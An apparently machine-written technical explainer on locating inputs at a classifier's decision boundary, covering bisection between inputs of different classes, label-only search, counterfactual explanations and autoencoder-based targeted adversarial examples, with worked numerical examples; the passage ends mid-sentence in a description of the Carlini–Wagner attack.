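# Finding inputs near a classifier's decision boundary with adversarial generation and line search

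## What it means for an input to be near the decision boundary

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph to a type of animal or a set of medical measurements to a diagnosis. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. A trained network divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, and every input in a region gets the same class. The decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet. Knowing exactly where it lies would mean knowing every prediction the network could make, so researchers who study how a network behaves, or where it goes wrong, often want examples of inputs on the boundary. These are hard to find because ordinary data seldom contain any and the space of possible inputs is enormous.

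The standard example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. A network takes the image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in 784-dimensional space. There are ten classes, one per digit.

### Scores, probabilities and the boundary

The network first computes one number per class, the logit. A logit can take any value, and a higher one favours its class. Write z_k for the logit of class k. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

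f_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_c))

Here x is the input and c is the number of classes. The results are called probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1, but the formula doesn't ensure that nine in ten images with 0.9 for "7" are sevens. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Since the exponential function is always increasing and all classes share the same denominator, the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and two classes have equal probabilities exactly when they have equal logits.

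Now take two classes, a source class s from which a search starts and a target class t towards which it moves. An input x lies on the decision boundary between them when

f_s(x) = f_t(x), and no other class has a higher probability.

*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) define the boundary by equality alone, omitting the second condition, that no other class is more probable. This makes no difference with two classes. With three, an input could have probabilities of 0.05 for s, 0.05 for t and 0.90 for a third class. It satisfies the equation but is well inside the third class's region, so a slight change to it will produce neither s nor t. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires the two probabilities to be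 both equal and maximal, as in the definition above. Karimi and colleagues in effect restore this condition, since they abandon their search whenever it reaches a third class.

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) define the boundary without an equation. A point belongs to the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains points with different predictions. When the logits vary continuously with the input, at least two classes must tie for the highest logit at any such point, so this definition gives the same surface as the equation.

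Burfitt and colleagues note that for a two-class network with smooth activation functions, the decision boundary almost certainly has one dimension fewer than the input space, as a line does in a plane. It therefore has no volume, and a search with finite precision has to accept a tolerance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) accepts a point when the two logits differ by no more than a set threshold; Karimi and colleagues suggest a difference in probability below 0.0001. From here on, a boundary point is an input on the boundary or within a stated tolerance of it. Karimi and colleagues call it a "borderline instance". Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, use the term "flip point", and some papers say "boundary input".

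### A small gap or a small distance

A tolerance in probability and a tolerance in distance are different things, and the word "near" covers both.

Start with probability. The probability gap is the absolute difference |f_s(x) − f_t(x)|. With only two classes, softmax gives

f_s − f_t = (exp(z_s) − exp(z_t)) / (exp(z_s) + exp(z_t)).

Divide the top and the bottom by exp((z_s + z_t)/2) and write d for z_s − z_t. The right-hand side becomes

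(exp(d/2) − exp(−d/2)) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)),

which is the hyperbolic tangent of d/2. Hence

probability gap = |tanh((z_s − z_t)/2)|.

The gap depends only on the difference between the logits, and it rises quickly. A difference of 1 gives a gap of 0.46, a difference of 5 gives 0.987, and a difference of 10 gives 0.9999. Near zero, the gap is about half the logit difference, so a tolerance of 0.0001 in probability allows the logits to differ by about 0.0002.

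With more than two classes, the same algebra gives the same expression multiplied by f_s + f_t. An input with probabilities 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95 therefore has a gap of only 0.01 between the first two classes, even though their relative probabilities are 60% and 40%, because both classes are unlikely. As in the (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) example, a small gap is weak evidence that the input is near the decision boundary unless s and t are the two most probable classes.

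The formula does not give the distance from x to the boundary. Converting the gap to a distance requires knowing how steeply the logit difference changes as the input moves. Suppose it grows by k for every unit of distance straight away from the boundary, where one unit is the change that turns a single MNIST pixel from black to white. In a steep classifier with k = 1,000, an input 0.01 units from the boundary has a logit difference of 10 and a gap of 0.9999. The classifier appears almost certain, but a change the size of one hundredth of a pixel's black-to-white range would flip its prediction. In a flat classifier with k = 0.01, an input one unit away has a gap of only 0.005. The tolerance of 0.0001 therefore admits points up to 0.02 units from the boundary in the flat classifier, but only up to 0.0000002 units in the steep one.

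Dividing all the logits by 10 shrinks every gap between them tenfold, but equal logits remain equal, so the boundary does not move. Liang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models, where the divisor is the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature shrinks the gap in log-probability without moving the boundary.

How well the two kinds of nearness agree in trained networks therefore has to be measured. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) did this for 32 image classifiers, comparing the logit margin (the highest logit minus the second highest) with the distance to the boundary in input space. (*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, from 2023, calls that distance the "margin".) There is good reason to expect some agreement, because the last layer of such a network is linear. In the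 space of embeddings, the vectors that the network computes just before that layer, the distance to the boundary between two classes is exactly the logit difference divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. But the earlier layers can stretch one part of the input space and squeeze another, so this formula does not give the distance in input space.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated each of 10,000 test images' distance to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest change that altered the prediction. They then ranked the images by distance and by logit margin and computed the Kendall correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 across 32 networks and was at least 0.68 for all but two. The researchers also used a low logit margin to flag fragile images,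 meaning those whose prediction could be flipped by changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. When set to catch 95 per cent of the fragile images, this test also wrongly flagged about 83 per cent of the robust images for the two networks with lower correlations, compared with 12 to 33 per cent for the other thirty.

So a small logit margin is often a fair sign of a small distance to the boundary, at least in these networks. All 32 had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately perturbed images with the correct labels. Ngnawé and colleagues concentrated on such networks because in fragile ones practically every image lies close to the boundary, so the distances may be uninformative. The result should not be assumed to hold for ordinarily trained networks. They also point out that if the logit margin can grow by at most L per unit of distance,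 an input very close to the boundary must have a small margin, but an input with a small margin may still be far from the boundary.

Researchers still use the logit margin as a substitute for distance to the boundary in input space, because the margin takes a single pass through the network, while the exact distance is intractable to compute for deep networks. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) define the neighbourhood of the boundary by distance in input space, then look for inputs in it by their low logit margins. This substitution is reasonable, but how well it works depends on the network.

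### Why adversarial examples lie past the boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In a targeted adversarial example, the wrong class is chosen in advance. For example, someone might add faint grey marks to a picture of a 4 to make the network predict 9. In an untargeted adversarial example, any wrong class will do.

Karimi and colleagues argue that adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to flip the prediction, are close to the decision boundary but not on it. The way these examples are made supports this, because an attack succeeds only when a wrong class scores highest. The search that Paiton and colleagues use, for instance, requires the highest wrong score to be strictly greater than the correct class's score. On the boundary the two scores are equal, so the search would count a boundary point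 as a failure.

Many attacks keep pushing the input after it crosses the boundary. A common objective is the cross-entropy loss, −log f_t(x), which falls as the target's probability rises. At a two-class boundary, where f_t is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and it keeps falling towards zero as f_t approaches 1. Minimising it moves the input deeper into the target region until something else, usually a penalty on the size of the change, stops it. Other attacks have an explicit setting for depth. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) compared untargeted attacks at two settings of a confidence margin, the minimum amount by which the wrong class's logit must exceed the right one's. A margin of 0 requires only misclassification, while a margin of 40 requires the wrong class to be at least exp(40), or about 2 × 10^17, times as probable as the right one. On a normally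 trained MNIST network, the average change per image, as a root mean square over pixels, was 0.073 at a margin of 0 and 0.214 at 40.

An adversarial example found with a margin of 0 lies only just across the boundary in distance, but its class probabilities may be far from tied, because a steep network can go from a tie to near certainty within that short distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also point out that a continuous model has no closest adversarial example, since for any point strictly beyond the boundary there is another slightly closer to the original input. The closest point on the boundary is a well-defined target to search for.

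An adversarial example and the original image lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so the line between them must cross it. The length of that line is an upper limit on the original's distance from the boundary. The crossing also makes adversarial examples good endpoints for bisection, which repeatedly halves a line between two differently classified inputs.

### What a useful boundary point must satisfy

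Researchers use boundary points for different purposes. Paiton and colleagues locate the boundary in many directions around an image to measure its distance and curvature. Lee and colleagues test whether a network still behaves the same after being split into smaller components. They compare the models near the boundary because two models with similar test accuracy can still behave differently there. Boundary points also help explain individual decisions. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) computes the smallest change to an input that brings a two-class model to a tie, with both outputs at one half. The direction of that change indicates which features weighed most in the decision. For training, *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) proposes retraining on the examples closest to their flip points, on the grounds that these examples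 do the most to determine where the boundary lies.

Most of this work requires more than a tie between two probabilities. Karimi and colleagues want the probabilities of the two classes to be as nearly equal as possible and the input to resemble real data. They give two reasons for the second requirement. The first is that the failures that matter for safety are those that could actually occur. The second is that training shapes the boundary where there are training examples, while elsewhere its position has little to do with the task. Burfitt and colleagues encountered this problem when they measured the boundary's extent. They tried the whole cube of possible images as well as regions close to the data, but left the whole-cube results out of their main comparison because noise made them less informative.

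The first demand is easier to check than the second. A computer can measure the gap between class probabilities to any desired precision, but Karimi and colleagues checked the second demand by looking at the images. A method can therefore achieve a very small probability gap with images that no one would recognise as anything.

Generating random inputs and keeping those near the boundary is inefficient. Suppose, generously, that the logit difference between s and t is spread evenly from −10 to 10 over random images and that no third class interferes. A probability gap below 0.0001 requires a logit difference within 0.0002 of zero, which about one image in 50,000 has. A fast computer could still find such images, but almost every sample would be useless. Following the network's gradient to improve the failed samples may not work either. Burfitt and colleagues found that, in networks trained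 long past their best test performance, the gradients often vanished at points far from the boundary, and many were exactly zero.

Randomly generated images have almost no chance of resembling real data. Most of an MNIST image is black background. If a plausible digit needs at least 500 of its 784 pixels, no matter which, to be darker than a tenth of full brightness, then uniform random pixels achieve this about once in 10^292 tries, and the remaining pixels must still form a digit. Searching systematically is no better. Burfitt and colleagues point out that a grid with 100 values per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100^n in n dimensions, which for MNIST comes to 10^1568. Karimi and colleagues consider random generation very unlikely to work even at 100 dimensions.

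Starting from real images and adding noise is more promising. Karimi and colleagues dismiss this approach because there are too many directions to try, which seems a little too quick. Warren He and colleagues tried 1,000 random perpendicular directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 784 directions on MNIST. They moved forwards and backwards along each direction, checking the prediction at regular steps until it changed. This finds the boundary to within one step, but it doesn't control which class lies on the other side, and the image gets noisier the further the search goes. To reach the boundary with a chosen class, it helps to have an input from that class to aim at.

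## Bisection between two inputs of different classes

With one input from the source class and one from the target class, the search for the boundary shrinks from hundreds of dimensions to one. Call the two inputs x_s and x_t. Every point on the straight line between them has the form

x(a) = (1 − a) x_s + a x_t,

where a runs from 0 at the source end to 1 at the target end. For images, each pixel of x(a) is a weighted average of the same pixel in the two originals, so the halfway image looks like a double exposure. Somewhere along the line the predicted class has to change. Bisection finds such a place by repeatedly halving the line and keeping a half whose ends belong to different classes.

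### The algorithm and its guarantee

Karimi and colleagues use this version:

1. Take x_s as the left endpoint and x_t as the right endpoint.
2. Average the two endpoints to get the midpoint.
3. Classify the midpoint. If its class is s, it replaces the left endpoint. If its class is t, it replaces the right endpoint. If it belongs to any other class, stop and report failure.
4. If the probability gap at the midpoint is below a chosen threshold, return the midpoint. Otherwise go back to step 2.

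Let g(a) be the logit difference z_s − z_t at the point x(a). It is positive at a = 0, where the classifier predicts s, and negative at a = 1, where it predicts t. A standard neural network is a chain of continuous operations, so g is continuous and, by the intermediate value theorem, equals zero somewhere between a = 0 and a = 1. The two logits are equal there, and if s and t are the only classes, that input is on the decision boundary. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, use the same reasoning for two-class networks to show that the line must cross the boundary at least once because its ends are in different classes. Each replacement in step 3 keeps g positive at the left end and negative at the right end, so the argument also applies to the shorter segment.

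With three or more classes, g still has to reach zero, but a third class may have a higher logit at that point.

The current endpoints bracket a crossing. The bracket starts as the whole segment and halves at each step, so the n-th midpoint is at most 2^−n times the segment's length from a crossing. Ten midpoints get within a thousandth of the length and twenty within a millionth, with one classification per midpoint. These bounds don't depend on the number of input dimensions, which is the main attraction of the method.

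### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes and the logit difference along the segment is 6 − 20a. It falls from 6 at a = 0 to −14 at a = 1 and is zero at a = 0.3. The gap at each midpoint is the absolute value of the hyperbolic tangent of half the logit difference.

| Midpoint | Bracket | a | Logit difference | Probability gap | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.964 | target |
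| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.462 | source |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | −1.5 | 0.635 | target |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | −0.25 | 0.124 | target |

The gap rises between the second midpoint and the third. This isn't an error, because a new midpoint can be further from the crossing than the previous one even though the bracket shrinks at every step.

Seventeen halvings guarantee a gap below 0.0001. Such a gap requires a logit difference within about 0.0002 of zero, which at a slope of 20 means that a must be within 0.00001 of 0.3. 2^−16 is about 0.000015, which is too large, and 2^−17 is about 0.0000076, which is small enough. In this case the sixteenth midpoint already happens to be close enough. More generally, if the logit difference changes at a constant rate, by a total of m over the segment, n halvings guarantee a gap below β once 2^n exceeds m/(2β). A real network's slope varies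 along the line, so the number of halvings needed for the guarantee depends on the steepest slope near the crossing.

If the slope is 100 times steeper, the logit difference is 600 − 2000a. The crossing stays at 0.3, but a must be within 0.0000001 of it, which takes 24 halvings. That is only seven more, so the steeper slope adds little computing time, but it does use up numerical precision. Most networks compute with 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, these numbers are 2^−24 apart, which is also the furthest the twenty-fourth midpoint can be from the crossing.

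On an even steeper line, the search can exhaust 32-bit precision before it reaches the threshold. Once the endpoints are neighbouring 32-bit values in every pixel, their midpoint rounds to one of them and the next step repeats the last. The loop that Karimi and colleagues print has no step limit, so it would never end. Capping the number of steps fixes that, though the search may then return an input whose gap exceeds the threshold. Lee and colleagues' claim that bisection yields samples arbitrarily close to the boundary therefore holds only in exact arithmetic.

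### Saving the result as an image

Image files store pixel values much less precisely than 32-bit numbers do. MNIST stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the pixel values of a boundary point fall between whole numbers. After eight halvings, the ends of the bracket differ by less than one brightness step in every pixel, so the changes made by the last nine halvings in the example are mostly too small to be stored in the file.

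Rounding can put the saved image on either side of the boundary, and the size of the resulting gap depends on the slope. If the two endpoints are 10 units apart, where a unit is again the change that turns one pixel from black to white, the logit difference 6 − 20a falls by 2 per unit. Rounding moves each pixel by up to half a brightness step, and if these errors are independent and evenly spread, they typically add up to a movement of about 0.0011 units in any one direction. If no direction is steeper than the line, the logit difference shifts by about 0.002 and the gap becomes about 0.001, ten times the tolerance. On the line that is 100 times steeper, the typical gap after rounding is 0.11.

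A simple precaution is to round each midpoint to 8-bit pixel values before classifying it. If both endpoints were 8-bit images, the search then ends with two 8-bit images, one in each class, that differ by at most one brightness step in any pixel. Neither has tied probabilities, and possibly no 8-bit image on that line does, but the change of prediction between them is real.

### A third class in the way

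Suppose the source class has logit 4 − 8a, the target class has logit 8a − 4, and a third class has a constant logit of 1. At a = 0 the logits are 4, −4 and 1, so the classifier predicts the source class. At a = 1 it predicts the target class by the same margin. At the first midpoint, a = 0.5, the logits are 0, 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The classifier therefore predicts the third class, and the algorithm reports failure at step 3.

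The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because the gap between source and target at this midpoint is exactly zero. A program that tested the gap before the class would return the midpoint as a perfect boundary point.

The reported failure is correct in this example, because the line contains no boundary point between source and target. The third class has the highest logit between a = 0.375 and a = 0.625, so the line passes from the source region into the third class's region and then into the target region. But the search can also fail when such a boundary point exists. Suppose the line runs through the source region up to a = 0.4, a third class up to 0.6, the source region again up to 0.8, and then the target region. The first midpoint falls in the third class, so the search stops, even though the line crosses from source to target at 0.8.

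Stopping the search when it meets a third class is the strictest remedy, and it ensures that every boundary point found lies between the two chosen classes. Karimi and colleagues accept the occasional failure and describe the search as quite effective in practice. However, the pairs lost this way are not random. The remaining boundary points come only from pairs where the search met no third class, so they may poorly represent the parts of the boundary where several classes are close together.

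A more lenient version treats everything outside the source class as one class. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) compare a class's score with that of the highest-scoring other class. If s is the source class, the quantity z_s − max z_k, taken over all k other than s, is positive at the source end and negative at the target end. It is also continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere between them. At that point, s ties with the highest-scoring other class. In the example, the midpoint 0.5 is not in the source class and becomes the right endpoint, while 0.25 is in it and becomes the left endpoint. At the next midpoint, 0.375, the source and the third class tie at 0.47 each. This point is on a decision boundary, but not the one between the source and target classes.

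One can also treat all classes other than the target as a single class. The same three steps then lead to 0.625, where the target ties with the third class. Chen and colleagues use this approach for targeted adversarial attacks, which only need to reach the target region.

The remaining option is to choose endpoints that are closer together, because a shorter line has less room for a third region. Moving the endpoints inwards along the same line to 0.3 and 0.7 in the example doesn't help, because the third class is still between them, so the new pair has to come from somewhere else. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) work with two classes, but their way of choosing pairs also applies to more than two. They find the k training examples of the opposite class nearest to the input being explained, bisect towards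 each and keep the closest of the k boundary points. Karimi and colleagues start from adversarial examples instead, as do Lee and colleagues.

Grajewski and Kleefeld (2023), in *Detecting and approximating decision boundaries in low dimensional spaces*, divide a square into three regions and pair each sample point with its nearest neighbour from another region. They show that even with this pairing, the line between a point in region 3 and a point in region 1 can miss the border between those two regions. They report that this is rare and that their program has fallbacks. For example, when the program later fills gaps along a border, it places two trial points, one on each side of the border's expected position. If both fall in the same region, it reflects one of them to the other side and tries again at growing distances, usually up to three times. It gives up as soon as one falls in a third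 region. These results are encouraging, but they come from two and three dimensions, so they give little indication of how often lines between images meet a third class.

### Several crossings on one line

Even with only two classes, the line may cross the boundary more than once. Suppose the classifier predicts the source class from 0 to 0.1, the target from 0.1 to 0.2, the source again from 0.2 to 0.7, and the target from there on. The first midpoint, 0.5, is in the source class, so bisection discards the left half, which contains two of the three crossings, and converges to the third at 0.7. Taking this result as the distance from x_s to the boundary along the line would overestimate that distance sevenfold.

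Bisection cannot detect whether a line crosses the decision boundary more than once. It returns one crossing, and which one depends on where the midpoints fall. It also needs endpoints of different classes, so it cannot start on a line that begins in the source class, passes through the target class and returns, even though that line has two crossings.

An alternative to bisection is to classify points at small steps along the line. Guan and Loew do this with steps of 1/256 of the segment and keep the point whose probability is closest to 0.5. They note that the number of classifications grows as 1/ε for a step of size ε, whereas binary search would need only about log(1/ε). With their step size, their method takes 257 classifications, counting both ends, while binary search would take about eight.

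The walk finds every stretch of a different class that is longer than a step. It would find all three crossings in the example with three crossings. It can still miss a stretch that begins and ends between two neighbouring samples.

A walk is also imprecise on steep lines. In the worked example, where the crossing is at 0.3, the nearest of Guan and Loew's sample points is 77/256, or about 0.3008. For the line with slope 20, the gap between the two class probabilities at that point is 0.008. For the line that is 100 times steeper, the gap is 0.65, and the probabilities are far from equal, at 0.83 and 0.17.

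The two methods work well together. The walk finds the intervals over which the class changes, and bisection then locates the crossing in each. Starting from intervals of 1/256 of the line, each crossing takes nine more halvings to reach the precision of seventeen halvings of the whole line, so three crossings take 257 + 27 = 284 classifications. That is little computation for one line, but a lot for a million. The combined method finds the first crossing on the line, up to the resolution of the walk, but not the nearest boundary point, which usually lies in another direction.

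### Searching with labels alone

The algorithm of Karimi and colleagues needs probabilities only to decide when to stop. Without probabilities, the search can stop when the bracket is short enough. Grajewski and Kleefeld continue until the endpoints are at most 2ε apart and then return the midpoint, which is at most ε from the boundary. This version works for any classifier that returns a class, including an online service that returns nothing else.

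Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that explanations should rest on the decision boundary alone, even when probabilities are available, because classifiers learn to make accurate decisions and the probabilities they output are often poorly calibrated. They point out that someone refused a mortgage may not care whether a better credit score would have lowered the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what would have changed the bank's decision.

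How short the final bracket should be depends on how it will be used. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) starts with two points less than ε apart, one inside a region and one outside, and traces the rest of the region's border. It draws a circle of radius ε around each point, classifies one of the two points where the circles intersect, adds that point to the inside or outside set, and repeats. A single bisection can therefore supply the starting pair for tracing a whole curve, though only in two dimensions.

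High-dimensional attacks need a much shorter bracket. Chen and colleagues classify random points very close to the boundary point to estimate which way the boundary faces, and this estimate is valid only near the boundary. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), Chen and colleagues' attack stops bisecting when the bracket is shorter than d^(−3/2) times the distance to the original image, where d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST this is about 1/22,000 of the distance, which takes 15 halvings. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 1/58,000,000, which takes 26 halvings and is finer than 32-bit numbers can reliably resolve.

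*PopSkipJump* deals with classifiers whose labels vary at random. Ordinary bisection is unreliable for these classifiers because one wrong label can make it discard the half of the interval that contains the only boundary crossing, and later steps never return to that half.

A short bracket does not guarantee a small probability gap. If the final bracket is a thousandth of the segment, the midpoint can be up to 0.0005 of the segment from the crossing. With a slope of 20, the gap there is at most 0.005, but with a slope of 2,000 it can be 0.46. A user who sees only labels cannot tell which case applies.

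Some classifiers may have no point where the two classes are equally probable. A decision tree that labels patients by whether their cholesterol exceeds 240 might output a probability of 0.1 up to that value and 0.9 above it. Bisection will converge on 240, where the label changes, but the probability is never 0.5, because the intermediate value theorem does not apply to functions that jump. The same can happen with a random forest, which combines many such trees.

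### Bisection for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that flips its prediction. For a patient whom a model classifies as having heart disease, it might be a reduction in cholesterol that makes the model predict no disease. That reduction would change the model's prediction, but it might not help the patient. In *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, Sin and Toutounchian (2025) find such changes with a method called Segmented Sampling for Boundary Approximation (SSBA), which uses label-only bisection.

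SSBA first collects training examples that the model classifies correctly, then draws random pairs with one member from each class and bisects between them. It stops when the remaining interval is shorter than 0.001 of the original segment, which takes ten halvings. Because this tolerance is relative to the segment's length, a pair 50 units apart can leave an error of 0.05 units. The method stores every boundary point it finds, looks up the one nearest to the person in question, and moves slightly past it so that the prediction flips.

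With 50 features, SSBA produced 100,000 boundary points in 0.9 seconds on a graphics processor. Sin and Toutounchian also tried classifying a regular grid of points. With two features, a grid of 22,500 points took 28.1 seconds and yielded 311 boundary points. With ten features and ten values per feature, the grid would have needed 745 gigabytes of memory.

To evaluate the counterfactuals, they compared SSBA with two open-source packages. DiCE offers three search methods that need no gradients, and Alibi follows the model's gradient to reduce a combination of prediction error and distance. They used four datasets: a toy set of 20 points with two features, a synthetic set of 2,000 points with 20 features, Adult Income (over 26,000 people and eight features, labeled by whether each person earns more than $50,000) and Heart Disease (over 500 people and 13 features). In the last two, some features,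 such as sex, had to stay fixed. The table gives average distances, where smaller is better, and uses the best DiCE result in each comparison.

| Data and model | Features free to change | SSBA | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, support vector machine | all | 3.299 | 4.966 (DiCE) |
| Toy, neural network | all | 1.532 | 1.513 (Alibi) |
| Synthetic, logistic regression | all | 5.404 | 10.163 (DiCE) |
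| Synthetic, neural network | all | 2.195 | 0.890 (Alibi) |
| Adult Income, random forest | some | 2.102 | 2.190 (DiCE) |
| Adult Income, neural network | some | 2.306 | 2.552 (Alibi) |
| Heart Disease, support vector machine | some | 18.425 | 20.208 (DiCE) |
| Heart Disease, neural network | some | 6.541 | 11.759 (Alibi) |

SSBA wins six of the eight comparisons, but most of these wins are weaker than they look. In the four rows with fixed features, Sin and Toutounchian let the remaining features move by up to 20 per cent, then measure the distance from the result to the nearest boundary point that SSBA itself generated, rather than the size of the change. The result may not have crossed the boundary. SSBA also chooses its answer by minimising this distance, so the comparison strongly favours it.

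In the rows where all features could change, the distance does measure the size of the change. But DiCE had to return 100 counterfactuals for each toy point and five for each synthetic one, all of which are included in its average, whereas SSBA returned only its nearest. The comparison with Alibi is fairer, since both methods return one answer. SSBA's and Alibi's changes are nearly the same size with two features, but with 20 features Alibi's are less than half as large as SSBA's.

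Sin and Toutounchian attribute that loss to the sparsity of their boundary points, which seems right. A line between two randomly chosen people passes close to a third only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the number of features grows. SSBA takes its bisection from Vlassopoulos and colleagues, who start every line at the person to be explained and aim at the nearest members of the other class. SSBA gives up the advantage of starting from that person so that it can reuse the same boundary points for everyone.

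Each feature of a point found by bisection is a weighted average of two observed values, so it stays within the range found in the data. This rules out a patient aged 200, but not an implausible combination of ordinary values. For example, Guan and Loew's boundary images between cats and dogs, made from the same kind of average, have valid pixel values but look like mixed cat and dog photos.

### Does the proof extend to more classes?

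Sin and Toutounchian also prove that bisection works, which they say Vlassopoulos and colleagues had not done. They colour the inputs of one class red and those of the other blue, and draw a line between a red point and a blue one. The midpoint replaces the end that has the same colour, so the shorter line still has one end of each colour. After enough halvings the ends are closer together than any chosen ε, and they count a point that close to both colours as a boundary point. The proof does not use continuity, so it also covers random forests, but for the same reason it does not show that the two classes are equally probable at the boundary point.

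The proof assumes two classes. With a third class, the midpoint may be green, and then neither replacement rule applies. The claim itself does not always hold for a chosen pair of classes. In the example with logits 4 − 8a, 8a − 4 and 1, the ends of the line are red and blue, but the line contains no border between red and blue.

A weaker claim still holds, because the same argument applies if all classes except the first are treated as one. SSBA's program already treats them this way, since it replaces the left endpoint when the midpoint has the first class's label and the right endpoint otherwise. On a model with many classes, it would still end at the edge of the first class's region, but any other class could be on the other side. A patient who wants to know what would change a diagnosis to "healthy" might therefore get a boundary point next to a different disease.

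## Training an autoencoder to push inputs into a chosen class

Bisection is more likely to succeed when its endpoints are close together, and a targeted adversarial example is close to the image it was made from. An attacker can compute such an example separately for each image, or train one network to change any source-class image so that the classifier assigns it to the target class. Karimi and colleagues train an autoencoder to do this.

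### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder is two networks in a row. The encoder compresses the input to a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. For MNIST, the code might have 32 numbers in place of 784 pixels. This bottleneck prevents the autoencoder from simply copying its input. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. Ordinary training minimises the reconstruction error, the squared difference between output and input summed over the pixels.

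Write g(x) for the autoencoder's output. To make it a generator of targeted adversarial examples, add a second term to the loss:

loss(x) = ‖g(x) − x‖² − w log f_t(g(x))

The second term is the cross-entropy with the target class t, multiplied by a weight w that sets its importance relative to the reconstruction error.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Pass a batch of source-class images through the encoder and decoder.
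2. Compute the squared error between the outputs and the originals.
3. Pass the outputs through the classifier and compute the cross-entropy with class t.
4. Work backwards from the loss to each output pixel. The reconstruction error contributes the gradient 2(g(x) − x). The cross-entropy contributes −w times the gradient of log f_t, which requires going back through every layer of the classifier.
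5. Carry the sum of the two gradients back through the decoder and encoder, and adjust their parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

The classifier's parameters stay fixed throughout training. If they could change, training might lower the loss by making the classifier assign every input to class t, which would reveal nothing about the original boundary. The procedure needs correct labels only to select images of the source class.

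### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier gives the target class the probability σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) at the point a. The boundary is at 0 and the source class is on the negative side. Take the input x = −2 and let the autoencoder produce any output a. The loss is then

(a + 2)² − w log σ(a).

It is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means

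2(a + 2) = w(1 − σ(a)).

The left side is the pull back towards the original, and the right side is the push towards the target class. The output lands on the boundary only if the two sides are equal at a = 0, where σ is one half. This gives 4 = w/2, so w = 8. The table shows the result for other weights and inputs.

| Input | Weight | Output a | Target probability | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
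| −2 | 0.8 | −1.66 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| −2 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −2 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 8 | −1.04 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

An input x needs a weight of 4|x| to reach the boundary exactly. Training uses one weight for all inputs, so the outputs for inputs far from the boundary stop short of it and those for nearby inputs overshoot. The required weight also depends on the classifier's steepness k. If the target probability is σ(ka), the weight becomes 4|x|/k, and in a real network the steepness varies across the input space.

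Even for a single input, the weight would have to be extremely accurate. Near w = 8, the output moves by about an eighth of a unit for each unit of weight, so a probability gap below 0.0001 requires a weight within about 0.0016 of 8. It is more practical to choose a weight that is too high and then find the boundary by bisection, because an output that overshoots can still serve as an endpoint, while one that stops short is in the same class as the original. Before they bisect, Karimi and colleagues train a second autoencoder to push the first one's outputs back toward the original class. Thomas Walker, who reproduced their method, found the weight hard to set.

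A weight from one paper may also have a different effect in another. Averaging the pixel errors instead of summing them divides the reconstruction term by d, the number of pixels, so the weight must also be divided by d. On MNIST, a weight of 8 with summed errors is equivalent to about 0.01 with averaged errors. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the squared errors by 65,025, so the weight must grow by the same factor.

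### Optimising each image separately

Per-image attacks change the pixels directly. Projected gradient descent, one of the standard attacks, repeats the step

x_new = Π(x_old − δ sign(∇ loss_t(x_old))).

The loss is the cross-entropy with the target class, δ is the step size, and Π clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. *GraphRectify* (2026) gives the untargeted version, which instead adds the gradient of the loss for the correct class. Clipping guarantees that no pixel changes by more than ε, whereas the autoencoder's loss penalizes large changes but still permits them. But the attack, like the autoencoder, has nothing that makes it stop at the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, it moves the input from −2 until the clipping stops it. With ε = 1.5, the input ends at −0.5, short of the boundary, and with ε = 3, it ends at 1, past the boundary.

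The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change while forcing misclassification, as *AdvScan* (2026) explains. Its second term is

max(highest other logit − target logit, −K),

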